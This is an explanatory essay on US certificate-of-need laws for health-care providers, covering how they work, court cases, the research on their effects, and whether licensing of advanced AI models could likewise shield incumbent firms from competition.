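# Certificate-of-need laws as a warning about AI licensing

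## How certificate-of-need laws work and why states adopted them

A certificate-of-need (CON) law is a US state rule that bars health-care providers from opening or expanding a facility or buying certain equipment until a regulator finds that the public needs it. Thirty-five states and Washington, D.C., have such laws, according to *Repeal or Retool*, an article by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most states adopted them in the 1960s and 1970s to hold down hospital spending. Economists, many with ties to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argue that the laws protect existing hospitals from competition. Some opponents of licensing for advanced AI cite CON laws as a warning.

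CON laws differ from ordinary licensing in what the applicant has to prove. A licensing board checks competence, such as a surgeon's training or a nursing home's staffing. Another qualified surgeon can get a licence however many already practise in the town. A CON regulator applies a need test to decide whether the market requires another supplier at all. Cavanaugh (2026) writes in *CON Quarterly* that the regulator's primary task is "not to determine whether the provider is qualified". Cavanaugh is a lawyer who campaigns against these laws, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit drew the same distinction in *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022), when it upheld one. In practice the two tests overlap somewhat. Kentucky's regulators also look at an applicant's costs and the quality of its services, although the court observed that need and consistency with the state's health plan tend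 to carry the most weight.

### From application to decision

A provider must first find out whether its project requires a certificate. *50-State Scan of State Certificate-of-Need Programs* (2020), a tracker by the National Academy for State Health Policy, shows that states vary in the facilities they cover, the activities that trigger a review and the agency that decides. More than 30 services and technologies need a certificate in at least one state, most often nursing homes, psychiatric services and hospitals, according to *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026), a critical briefing paper from the libertarian Cato Institute. Some states also set a spending threshold. Maine raised its threshold for facilities from $3 million to $7.5 million in 2026.

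The regulator then compares the project with a state health plan, which forecasts need from population estimates and current use. Suppose, as an invented example, that an area has 100,000 residents who use 400 days of hospital care per 1,000 people a year. That makes 40,000 days, or about 110 occupied beds on an average day. Planners set a target occupancy of 80% to leave slack for busy weeks, so the area "needs" 137 beds. If its hospitals already have 140, the regulator refuses a newcomer, even one that would charge half as much or give better care, because the calculation includes neither price nor quality.

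Past use can also understate need. If some residents in the invented area put off treatment because the local hospital is expensive, and use falls to 350 days per 1,000, the same arithmetic gives a need of 120 beds, so the area appears to have 20 too many. Slivinski and Mitchell point out that incumbents, the firms already in the market, can improve their odds of keeping a rival out by holding use of their own facilities below the plan's threshold.

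Real cases follow this pattern. Washington State regulators refused a home health agency called Sunshine because two existing agencies expected fewer than 10,000 patient visits a year, the plan's target minimum, according to state Department of Health records. In North Carolina, an eye surgeon wanted an operating room for complex procedures, but regulators found no unmet need because the market already had 80 operating rooms, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The states quietly making it harder to open a new ASC*. A Florida appeals court upheld the refusal of a second hospice program in Sarasota County, though it called the case a "close call" and described the county's market as "monopolized" by one provider, public radio station WUSF (2018) reported.

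Competitors can usually comment on an application before the state decides. Kentucky gives public notice of an application, and "affected persons", who are often competitors, may request a hearing. When North Carolina's plan showed a need for one new hospice office in Rowan County, eight companies applied. Amedisys' *Comments in Opposition to Competing Applications* (2020) sets out one applicant's case against the other seven. An objection can turn a review of documents into something close to a trial, with lawyers, evidence and witnesses. Critics call this power to object to, delay or defeat a newcomer's application the "competitor's veto".

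The phrase overstates a little, because the regulator still decides and often approves applications. Slivinski and Mitchell cite an analysis that found approval rates of 51% in Virginia, 57% in Georgia and 77% in Michigan. But those rates leave out people who looked at the process and never applied, and nobody knows how many there are.

The losing side can usually appeal. In Kentucky, an applicant may ask a state court to find the refusal arbitrary or unsupported by substantial evidence. Incumbents can also challenge an approval in court, though a 2026 Mississippi law requires a party that appeals an approval to pay a successful applicant's reasonable legal fees.

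Applicants can spend months or years on preparation alone, some with help from specialist consultants, and some providers report losing hundreds of thousands of dollars in profit while they waited. WPLN's *Lawmakers make opening new hospitals in Tennessee easier* quotes a Tennessee state senator who described a "multi-month or even year process". These figures come mostly from applicants and critics and do not establish an average cost.

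Incumbents can also use delay to bargain with applicants. Suppose a hospital objects to a new clinic, which then faces a year of hearings with an uncertain result. The hospital offers to withdraw its objection if the clinic promises not to treat patients on the east side of town, and the clinic agrees. Slivinski and Mitchell report that some disputes do end this way. They note that such a deal would automatically violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, if the state did not facilitate it.

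State involvement has not always prevented federal antitrust action. The Department of Justice brought a case over a related agreement in West Virginia, where two hospitals both wanted to offer heart surgery, which required a CON. One of them, Princeton Community Hospital, agreed not to compete with the other in heart surgery. The two hospitals were close together in the same county, according to the West Virginia Health Care Authority's *Response to Competitive Impact Statement*, so the agreement mattered a good deal to local patients.

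### A home-care company in Louisville

*Tiwari v. Friedlander* is a useful case partly because the applicants' competence was never in dispute. Dipendra Tiwari, an accountant, and Kishor Sapkota, a home health aide, founded Grace Home Care in 2017 to serve the Nepali-speaking community in Louisville, Kentucky, which numbers in the thousands. They were ready to meet Kentucky's separate licensing rules for home health agencies, but they could not get a licence without a certificate of need.

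Kentucky's plan allowed a new agency into a county only if the formula showed at least 250 more patients in need. The threshold was 125 for an existing agency to expand and 50 for a hospital to start a home health business. The formula, which made no allowance for language, gave Louisville a need of minus 929 patients. Only 6 of Kentucky's 120 counties met the threshold for new agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky in *Tiwari v. Meier* (2020). That ruling came early in the same case and took its facts largely from the founders' complaint.

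Grace Home Care applied in March 2018. Baptist Health, which ran a competing home health business in the city, intervened and argued that the need figure fell short of the threshold. Grace Home Care did not respond, and the state refused the certificate. The founders could have challenged that decision in state court, but they sued in federal court instead, arguing that the law itself violated their Fourteenth Amendment right to earn a living and served only to protect incumbents.

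Federal courts judge economic laws by the rational-basis test, which is very lenient. A law survives if a legislator could plausibly have thought it served a legitimate purpose, even if it doesn't. In August 2020 the district court let the suit go forward because the founders had plausibly alleged that the law worsened the problems it was supposed to fix. The same court ruled for the state in April 2021, after both sides had filed expert reports.

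The Sixth Circuit affirmed that ruling in February 2022. It reasoned that a legislator could believe agencies with more patients would spread their fixed costs, gain experience and invest in training. It accepted a similar defence of the higher threshold for newcomers, reasoning that they have more overhead to cover. The founders had objected that an incumbent could expand each time the need reached 125, so it would never reach the 250 required for a newcomer. The judges treated this as a theoretical possibility that did not make the law unconstitutional.

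The judges wrote that the law passed "perhaps with a low grade but with a pass all the same", and that as legislators they would be inclined to make such laws the exception. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on November 21, 2022, according to Law360's *Dipendra Tiwari, et al., Petitioners v. Eric Friedlander*. The case therefore shows what a state may do but provides very little evidence about whether the Kentucky law worked.

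### Why states adopted the laws

Cavanaugh and Boden, in *Unleashing Opportunity in Healthcare*, trace the idea of a certificate of need (CON) to railroads in the late nineteenth century, when officials feared that competing lines would drive each other into insolvency. In 1964 New York became the first state to apply the idea to health care, and 26 more states followed within a decade. In 1974 Congress passed the National Health Planning and Resources Development Act, which required states to have a CON program to receive federal health funds. By the early 1980s every state except Louisiana had one.

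The case for the laws was stronger then than it may look now because of how the government paid for care. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programs for older people and people with low incomes, reimbursed providers based on what they spent. In most markets, a firm that buys a machine nobody uses takes the loss. But a hospital reimbursed this way could pass much of the cost to the government, and another hospital across town could then buy the same machine on the same terms. Legislators hoped to prevent this duplication by controlling the purchases.

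Roemer's law gave states another reason to limit hospital beds. Milton Roemer, a public-health researcher, observed around 1960 that insured patients tend to fill whatever beds hospitals build. They pay little of the bill and rely on a doctor to tell them whether to stay, and a doctor with empty beds nearby may admit more borderline cases. If extra beds create their own demand, competition will not reduce spending, and a cap on beds looks sensible. But the pattern could also arise because communities build more beds where more people are ill.

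Supporters also argued that the laws improve quality and fairness. A surgical team that performs an operation often may get better at it, so concentrating patients in fewer hospitals could save lives. The fairness argument concerns how hospitals cover the cost of treating patients who cannot pay. Manchester Times' *Tennessee legislature continues it’s piece by piece unwinding* describes how hospitals lose money on these patients and make it back on profitable services such as heart and knee surgery. A new surgery centre could take the profitable patients and leave the hospital with the rest. An adviser to Hawaii's governor made this argument to legislators in 2026, according to *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026), a report from HFMA, a trade association for hospital finance. The argument defends limited competition as a hidden subsidy for the poor, and it does not depend on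 the laws lowering costs.

### Why most states kept them

Congress repealed the 1974 act in 1986, after researchers had begun to doubt that the laws saved money. It also stopped reimbursing hospitals for whatever they spent, and Cavanaugh and Boden argue that this undermined the laws' original rationale. Some states, including California, dropped their laws, but most kept them. Critics usually say the laws survived because incumbents stand to lose from repeal.

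A CON law is an entry barrier, a cost or rule that newcomers must bear and that keeps some of them out. Every hospital that wants a scanner has to pay for it, but only a hospital that doesn't yet have one has to prove that the public needs it. A Department of Justice official argued that CON laws make it more expensive to invest in new services and can protect existing providers from rivals who might bring costs down.

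Certificate-of-need laws can let an existing provider earn what economists call rent, which is profit above the normal level that a firm earns because competition is restricted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a town's only heart unit can perform an operation for $40,000, including a normal profit, and charges $50,000. A second hospital would ordinarily offer the operation for $45,000. If the state refuses the second hospital a certificate, the first keeps its extra $10,000 per operation and has good reason to spend part of it on lawyers and lobbyists to defend the rule.

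Over time this can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The best-known account is the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. A few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than many customers who each lose a little, so the firms tend to get the regulation they want, even without bribery. At a CON hearing, the existing hospital sends its lawyers and figures, while the people who would use the proposed clinic do not know that they have an interest in the outcome.

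Regulatory capture is a better explanation for why the laws lasted than for why states adopted them, since Congress pushed most states to act to control costs. Incumbents also don't always want the barrier. Hospital associations have generally defended CON laws, but HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company based in Nashville, has pushed for repeal, and the Tennessee Hospital Association called itself neutral on that state's 2026 bill. HCA may favor repeal partly because it hopes to build in other hospitals' territory, where it is a newcomer.

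The federal government now pays states to loosen certificate-of-need laws, much as it once paid states to adopt them. States that loosen them score higher for a share of a $50 billion rural health fund. HFMA counts 17 states that pledged reforms in their applications, while CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* (2026) counts six that indicated such plans. Rhode Island repealed its requirement for many services in 2026 and ended direct competitors' right to oppose an application. Slivinski and Mitchell count 39 states that still have some kind of requirement, including Arizona and others whose laws cover only ambulances.

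Tennessee went further for hospitals. LegiList's *HB 819* (2026) summarizes an act under which new acute care hospitals will need no certificate from July 1, 2030, and satellite emergency departments and cardiac catheterization services will need none from July 1, 2028. Acute care hospitals will still need a licence. The act lets the state add licensing standards for new ones, which must require them to treat Medicaid patients and provide charity care on a scale comparable to similar hospitals. In effect, Tennessee still tries to protect care for poor patients, but through licensing requirements that apply to a new hospital regardless of how many others are nearby.

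## What studies of certificate-of-need laws have found

Critics of CON laws claim that the laws keep new providers out of the market, and that patients therefore pay more, travel further or get poorer care. Studies support the first claim fairly well, but support for the second is patchier. There is reasonable evidence that the laws fail to save money and that they worsen some hospital care, but very little good evidence about prices.

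Many of the researchers have ties to one side of the policy debate. Thomas Stratmann, who co-wrote many of the critical papers, is an economist at George Mason University and a scholar at its Mercatus Center. Matthew Mitchell has testified to legislators about the laws more than two dozen times. While working at Mercatus, he suggested outright repeal as one option for Missouri (Mitchell, 2022), and he later co-wrote *Certificate of Need Reform* for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against the laws. On the other side, the Kentucky Hospital Association, which defends that state's law, funded the most detailed recent review, *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026). Both authors are economists at the University of Kentucky, and the paper updates their 2025 review.

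### Comparing states with and without the laws

The simplest studies compare states that have CON laws with states that don't, after adjusting for differences such as age and income. *Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Increase Indigent Care?* (Stratmann and Russ 2014) took this approach, with financial support from Mercatus, using hospital data and records of which of 28 services each state regulated. The country had an average of 362 hospital beds per 100,000 people, and states with a CON law had 99 fewer than otherwise similar states. That is a gap of about 27% of the average, but a separate estimate in percentage terms gave only 13%, so the exact size is uncertain. States that required a certificate for MRI machines had 2.5 fewer hospitals offering MRI scans per 500,000 people, against an average of six.

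In the same paper, Stratmann and Russ tested the argument that hospitals use their protected profits to treat the poor. They looked at unpaid care from 2007 to 2010 and at Medicaid patients' share of hospital days from 2000 to 2010, and found no strong evidence that either was higher in CON states.

In *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (2016), Stratmann and a Mercatus colleague, Christopher Koopman, found that states with CON programs had 30% fewer rural hospitals per 100,000 rural residents. States that required a certificate for surgery centres, which perform operations that don't need an overnight stay, had 14% fewer of them in rural areas.

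The main problem with these comparisons is that states with CON laws differ from other states in more ways than researchers can measure. In a 2019 report, which the Kentucky Hospital Association has published on its website, Ascendient argues that states without the laws have more hospitals per person because they are more sparsely populated. Suppose two states each have a million people. A compact state might need only 8 large hospitals, while a state four times the size might need 20 small ones so that nobody has to drive for three hours. The larger state would have more hospitals per person regardless of its laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the difference disappeared when Ascendient counted hospitals per square mile instead.

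One way to reduce this problem is to compare places on either side of a state border. Stratmann did this for hospital quality, using regions where residents on both sides had similar ages, incomes and education. According to a Mercatus summary, *Certificate-of-Need Laws and Hospital Quality*, death rates within 30 days for patients with pneumonia, heart failure or a heart attack were 2.5% to 5% higher on the CON side. These are relative differences, so if 120 of every 1,000 patients died on the side without a CON law, 123 to 126 would die on the side with one. The gap was widest for patients who had a serious complication after surgery, with six more deaths per 1,000 on the CON side.

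Horwitz, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Technology Regulation Reconsidered*, also compared neighbourhoods across state borders. They found that those on the regulated side were 14% less likely to have an MRI provider, but found no similar gap for CT scanners. None of these researchers belongs to the Mercatus group, and one, the Harvard economist David Cutler, also worked on an influential study of repeal in Pennsylvania.

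Border studies also have weaknesses. Other state policies change at the border too, so a researcher may attribute their effects to the CON law. Providers can also set up just outside a regulated state to serve its patients. In an earlier study, Horwitz and Daniel Polsky found 6.4 more MRI machines per million people in unregulated border counties than in the regulated counties next to them, and interpreted this as a sign of such spillovers. The gap at the border may therefore be larger than the gap between the two states as a whole.

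### What happened when states repealed the laws

Repeal studies compare charges or other outcomes in a state before and after it repeals its law, and use states that kept their laws to estimate what would have happened without repeal. Suppose the average hospital charge rises from $10,000 to $12,000 in a state that repeals its law, and from $10,000 to $12,500 in states that don't. The estimated effect of repeal is then a $500 reduction, even though charges rose everywhere. This approach controls for differences between states that stay the same over time, such as geography.

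Critics cite a finding that hospital charges were about 5.5% lower five years after repeal. Mitchell and Slivinski's *After CON*, a law review article, repeats the figure, which comes from Bailey's 2016 Mercatus working paper, *Can Health Spending Be Reined In through Supply Constraints?* Bailey used hospital records from 1997 to 2011 and estimated that charges fell by 1.1% for each year since repeal, up to five years, which gives the 5.5% total.

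This number is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it measures hospital charges, the billed amounts that insurers usually bargain down substantially. Charges did not differ significantly when Bailey used a simple measure of whether a state had a CON law, and stricter laws made no significant difference either. The data also started after nearly all the repeals, and Wisconsin was the only state that added or dropped its whole program after 1997. The estimate therefore depends on Wisconsin and perhaps a few states that had repealed shortly before their records began. Pennsylvania, which repealed in 1996, was not in the sample. A later study by Bailey and two co-authors found that prices were higher in CON states, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *CON Appendix* (2023).

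Bailey's results on total spending rest on better data, which run from 1980 to 2009 and cover many repeals. In theory, a CON law can increase spending by raising prices, because patients with insurance don't cut back much when prices rise. Bailey cites an estimate that a 10% price increase reduces the use of health care by only 1.7%. A CON law that raised prices by 10% would then increase spending by about 8% (1.10 × 0.983 ≈ 1.08), even though patients used slightly less care.

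The estimates were smaller than that. States with CON laws spent 3.1% more per person, and spending was 4% lower five years after repeal. Bailey regards the finding that the laws don't reduce spending as robust, but writes that the finding of an increase depends on the period and how one measures the laws. Later estimates of the increase also vary. Bailey and Hamami (2019), in *Competition and Health-Care Spending*, put it at 10.5% using a household survey, while Courtemanche and Garuccio report a figure of about 3% from the version of that paper published in 2023.

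Repeal studies give stronger evidence on entry. Stratmann, Markus Bjoerkheim and Koopman studied six states that dropped the certificate requirement for surgery centres between 1991 and 2019. The number of centres per person rose by 44–47% statewide and by 92–112% in rural areas, and the growth levelled off after about ten years. Courtemanche and Garuccio call this paper particularly rigorous because it uses recent methods that correct for differences between states in the effect of repeal.

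In Pennsylvania, the number of hospitals offering heart bypass surgery rose from 43 to 64 between 1996 and 2003. Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found that patients' travel distance fell by about 9% and that more operations went to better surgeons, while the total number of operations did not change significantly. They concluded that the gain in quality roughly offset the cost of setting up the new programs. In New Jersey, which relaxed its rules for a heart imaging procedure in 1996, the number of facilities doubled and a large gap between Black and white patients disappeared. Neighbouring states did not see the same change.

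Effects on deaths across the whole population are harder to find. *The Relationship Between Certificate of Need Laws and Mortality* (Cantor, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) compared county death records from 1979 to 2004 in states that repealed their laws and states that did not. After repeal, overall deaths and deaths from heart disease did not change, while cancer deaths, mainly from lung cancer, fell briefly. The heart disease result is somewhat at odds with Stratmann's finding of higher death rates among heart patients, although many people with heart disease die outside hospital.

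Florida dropped its certificate requirement for general hospitals in 2019 and for most specialty hospitals in 2021. Mitchell and Slivinski count 285 hospitals before the reform and 301 in 2024. The number grew by 1% in the five years before the reform and by 6% in the five years after. But Florida's population also grew quickly, so the number of hospitals per person barely changed, nor did the numbers of surgery centres, neonatal intensive care units and drug treatment services per person change much. Hospital beds per person rose by 1.6% in the four years after the reform, after falling by 0.9% in the four years before it.

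Mitchell and Slivinski favour repeal, but they report that Florida's reform led to neither disaster nor "an avalanche of new services." They also find that states with few or no CON requirements have 29% more hospitals per person than states with four or more. One explanation for the contrast is that Florida needs more time, which would fit the ten years that surgery centres took to level off. Another is that much of the 29% gap comes from other differences between states, such as population density. Florida's experience alone can't show which explanation is right, partly because the pandemic began less than a year after the reform.

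Mitchell and Stratmann found that during the pandemic, hospitals in states with CON laws for beds were more likely to fill all their beds, but they found no effect when states temporarily relaxed the rules. Courtemanche and Garuccio suggest that hospitals may not have been able to add beds fast enough.

Repeal studies can also mislead, because states do not repeal at random. A legislature may repeal its law because it expects rapid growth, or it may change other health rules at the same time. There are also few repeals to study, and Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that older papers probably overstated their statistical confidence as a result. Programs also differ in strictness. One state may restrict new providers but let existing hospitals expand, while another does the reverse. The average effect across the two could be close to zero even if both laws have large effects.

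### What the literature reviews count

Mitchell (2025), in *Certificate-of-Need laws in healthcare*, reviewed 128 studies containing more than 450 tests and concluded that the laws increase spending, reduce access, undermine quality and fail to protect underserved groups. Mitchell and Slivinski later added a few newer papers and found that, of the tests with a clear implication, 53% linked the laws to a bad outcome, 12% linked them to a good one, and the rest showed no clear effect.

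The results were more one-sided for access than for cost. Of 88 tests on the availability of services, 80% linked CON laws to lower availability and 7% to higher. Of 45 tests on spending per service, 60% linked the laws to higher spending and 7% to lower. Of 24 tests on underserved groups, 88% found that the laws hurt these groups and none found that they helped.

A count like this gives every test the same weight, so a paper with ten tests counts ten times as much as a paper with one. A rough comparison of states counts as much as a careful study of repeal, and a null result from a small sample, which provides very little evidence, counts as much as a precise one.

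Courtemanche and Garuccio count papers by outcome, as shown below. They also mark the papers designed to isolate cause and effect, most of which study repeals or compare areas across state borders.

| Outcome | Laws raise it | Laws lower it | No clear effect | Papers with a causal design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing facilities and programs | 0 | 16 | 4 | 7 find a reduction, 3 no effect |
| Surgeries per hospital | 14 | 0 | 0 | 5 find an increase |
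| Prices | 3 | 4 | 1 | None |
| Hospital efficiency | 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 find a reduction |
| Quality of hospital-only care | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 of 6 find a reduction |
| Quality of care also available elsewhere | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 finds an increase |
| Hospital profits | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 find a reduction |

The first two rows are good evidence that the laws limit entry and send more patients to existing hospitals. Application records from Kentucky also suggest this. Among applications that went through a full review there between 2019 and 2023, regulators refused 57% of those that someone opposed and 16% of the others. Opposed applications took 10.2 months on average, compared with 5.4 months for unopposed ones. Some of this gap may exist because incumbents choose weaker applications to oppose. West Virginia refused only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors objected,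 so refusal rates can understate competitors' power to block applications.

The table's results on prices and profits fit the critics' argument less well. If the laws mainly let incumbents earn rent, profits should be higher where the laws exist, but most studies find the opposite or no effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio also calculated average operating margins for 2024 of 5.1% in CON states and 5.9% elsewhere. They offer two explanations. CON laws often stop existing hospitals from expanding too, and hospitals can't freely raise their prices, because the government sets some and insurers negotiate the others. Profits are also hard to measure, and a protected hospital may let its costs rise instead of reporting a larger surplus. The table's results on efficiency are consistent with that.

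The two reviews differ most in their policy conclusions. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that one could read Mitchell's original tally as showing that repeal is about as likely to fail to improve matters (49%) as to improve them (51%). But these percentages are shares of published tests, not the odds that a repeal will work. A law that takes applicants months of work and achieves nothing would also be worth repealing, even if every study of its effects on patients found none. An earlier review, Conover and Bailey's *Certificate of need laws*, covered 90 articles and also described the results as mixed.

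### The defenders' evidence

CON laws concentrate operations in fewer hospitals, as defenders say, and all 14 studies in the table found more surgeries per hospital under them. The best evidence that the extra practice saves lives is a 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that Medicare patients were more likely to die after bypass surgery in states without CON laws. Critics reply that studies of repeal have not found the same thing. One study of several states found that bypass deaths fell for a time after repeal, and one of Pennsylvania found no change. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad found that busy hospitals did fewer operations after repeal but busy surgeons did more, which may explain why deaths did not rise if the surgeon's experience matters more than the hospital's.

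Another argument is that the laws keep rural hospitals open. A study from 2000 found that rural hospitals in CON states were less likely to become another kind of provider. Ascendient reported that Ohio lost 14 hospitals with maternity programs after it repealed its law, though it's unclear how many would have closed anyway. But Stratmann, Bjoerkheim and Koopman found no evidence that repealing the laws for surgery centres led to rural hospital closures. A separate study of repeal in five states found that the number of rural hospitals rose.

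The finding of no increase in closures is weaker evidence than critics suggest, because closures are rare and the estimate is very imprecise. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculate that its margin of error includes an increase larger than the average closure rate in the states that repealed, so repeal could have doubled the number of rural closures and the study might not have detected it.

The concern about closures is closely related to the claim that newcomers take the most profitable patients, and there is decent evidence that they do. Courtemanche and Michael Plotzke found in earlier work that surgery centres attract the more profitable cases and that a hospital performs fewer outpatient operations when a centre opens nearby. A study that Stratmann and Russ cite found that hospitals in Arizona and Colorado responded to new specialty hospitals by offering fewer unprofitable services and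 more profitable ones.

Critics question whether protecting hospitals from competition helps the poor. They point out that CON states don't have more charity care, and that the profits of Pennsylvania's existing heart surgery hospitals fell after repeal but had recovered by 2002. Mitchell and Slivinski add that defending the laws as a way to help the poor contradicts their original purpose, because it assumes that protected hospitals collect more money from patients and insurers. This objection is strong mainly against defenders who also claim that the laws cut costs.

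The most favourable recent evidence for the laws concerns care outside hospitals. In a border study, Horwitz and colleagues, who have no ties to the hospital industry's side of the debate, found that Medicare patients in CON states had fewer of the scans that rarely help. Scans for ordinary low back pain were about 21% less common, according to Cavanaugh's summary, while use of more valuable scans did not differ. This is close to what legislators originally wanted from the laws.

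Seven studies looked at care that patients can also get outside hospitals, and five of them found better quality under CON laws, mostly for operations such as knee surgery and spinal fusion. Courtemanche and Garuccio suggest that the review process may screen out unsafe surgery centres, for example those with no plan for getting a patient to a hospital in an emergency. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the benefit comes from a safety check, which ordinary licensing could also provide.

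## The argument that AI licensing would have the same effect, and the replies

AI licensing requires a company to get government permission before it trains, releases or runs certain AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought the idea to wide attention at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. He asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. The agency could also revoke licences and enforce safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon backed licensing too, and compared it to a driving test.

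OpenAI already had a popular product and billions of dollars in backing, so critics suspected that a licence would protect it from rivals. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* made that charge within a week. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Vice that OpenAI and Google could use the rules to slow competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply. The economist Joshua Gans warned of an "incumbents' club" in *The thing about AI I am worried about*. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, accepts that Altman's fears are genuine but still regards a licence as an entry barrier.

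Critics of CON laws make much the same argument about hospitals, but explicit comparisons with AI licensing are hard to find. Searches that covered writing from the Mercatus Center, the Pacific Legal Foundation and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found no critic of AI licensing who mentions CON laws, though one may well exist. A blog post from Tennessee, Edmonds (2026), *The Pros of AI and the Removal of CONs*, covers both subjects, but it is about using AI in health care after the state's partial repeal of its CON laws. The comparison is therefore an inference from two similar arguments, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the people who made either one.

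### The precedents that critics use

Among the precedents that critics do name, the closest to a CON law is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline industry. The commentator Erick Erickson (2026) writes in *Against AI regulatory capture* that the board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major airline, in 40 years. He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that leading AI companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators. Erickson argues that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop startups. Airlines had to show the board that "public convenience and necessity" required their service, which is a need test. The board's record is therefore good evidence about need tests, but weaker evidence about a rule that requires only that a product be safe.

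Wheeler draws on experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcast licences came with duties to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got them weakened or removed. Wheeler concludes that the licences created "quasi-monopolies" whose owners turned economic power into political power. But the government limits broadcast licences partly because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Wheeler acknowledges that AI models don't interfere this way, so an AI regulator would have no similar reason to cap their number. Wheeler also wants more regulation than Altman proposed, with a new agency and standards that apply to all developers.

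*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, uses drug approval as its precedent. They wrote it after Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once "proven safe". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and the essay cites estimates that delays to such drugs cause thousands of deaths a year. Regulators take the blame when an approved drug hurts someone, but few people notice the deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. Drug approval is a more relevant precedent than the aviation board because the FDA doesn't ask whether the market has enough suppliers. But most of the harm in this example comes from delayed treatment rather than from protecting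 incumbents.

Yandle, an economist, compares Altman's proposal to the printing rights that Elizabeth I granted to a member of the printers' guild in sixteenth-century England. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle also applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which holds that a regulation is especially durable when one group supports it for moral reasons and another for profit. In the theory's example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the leading companies the bootleggers.

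The theory does not require anyone to be insincere. An R Street Institute essay that applies it to AI says many safety advocates plainly mean what they say. It also explains how a company can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. But the theory is a poor test of whether a rule is good. Doctors and a company that sells a safer paint might both support a ban on a poisonous paint, and the ban could still be worth having.

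### The argument in five steps

The critics' points add up to an argument much like the one against CON laws, although none of them sets it out in quite this form:

1. A developer needs the government's permission before it can enter the market.
2. Incumbents know more about the technology than the regulator does, so they help write the test.
3. Many compliance costs are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on newcomers.
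4. Nobody sees the firms that the rule keeps out, so they have little influence on it.
5. Protected firms have the money and motive to defend the rule, so it lasts.

If all five steps hold, licensing can protect incumbents even when legislators wanted only to prevent harm. The argument is plausible, but some steps are better supported than others.

There is a good case that incumbents would help write the test. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. Thierer and Chilson's earlier article, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), adds that an agency for a single industry is especially prone to regulatory capture, partly because both the agency and the industry would rather avoid disruption. But incumbents don't all want the same test. Erickson thinks rules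 that suit Anthropic and OpenAI would hurt Meta, which has released models for anyone to download.

A fixed licensing cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests, lawyers and paperwork for one approval cost $10 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 50% for one that takes in $20 million. Exempting small companies would help, but Americans for Prosperity objects that a startup would then have a reason to stay small enough to qualify.

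Any firms that AI licensing kept out would be hard to count, as they are under CON laws. The R Street essay notes that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered a market have no organisation to speak for them, while large companies have already paid to set up lobbying operations. The harm is therefore easy to overlook, but the critics' claim is also hard to check because they can't identify the missing companies.

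The last step of the argument needs the most caution. Licensed firms would probably defend a rule that protected them, but the studies of hospital profits suggest that a barrier to entry does not always produce extra profits.

### Whether a safety test can become a need test

Almost every serious proposal for AI licensing uses a safety test, which checks whether a product or its maker meets a safety standard, rather than a need test. Microsoft wanted a product's risks or capability to determine who needs a licence, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear accident prevention as templates.

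The number of companies already in the market should not affect the result. Studies of CON laws measure the effect of a rule that deliberately limits supply, so their estimates don't directly apply to AI.

Critics can reply that a regulator with enough discretion could turn a safety test into a need test. In a 2026 essay, Thierer and Chilson ask what "safety" means, who defines it and how long it takes to prove. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, raised a related problem in 2023 when he told Axios that regulators should know exactly what they are measuring before they consider licensing.

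Suppose three companies already sell licensed models that write software well, and a fourth applies with a similar one. If the rule sets a fixed standard, such as refusing at least 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, the fourth model passes or fails on its own results. But if the regulator weighs a model's risks against its benefits, as the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed at the same hearing as Altman, it could in effect apply a need test, by deciding that the fourth model adds a small risk and almost no benefit because the public already has three.

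Political pressure could have a similar effect. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* describes a hypothetical official at an AI agency whose decisions affect models that might take over some of the work of public schools. Teachers' unions are powerful in many states and would probably lobby the official, who could then base a safety decision partly on protecting teachers' jobs.

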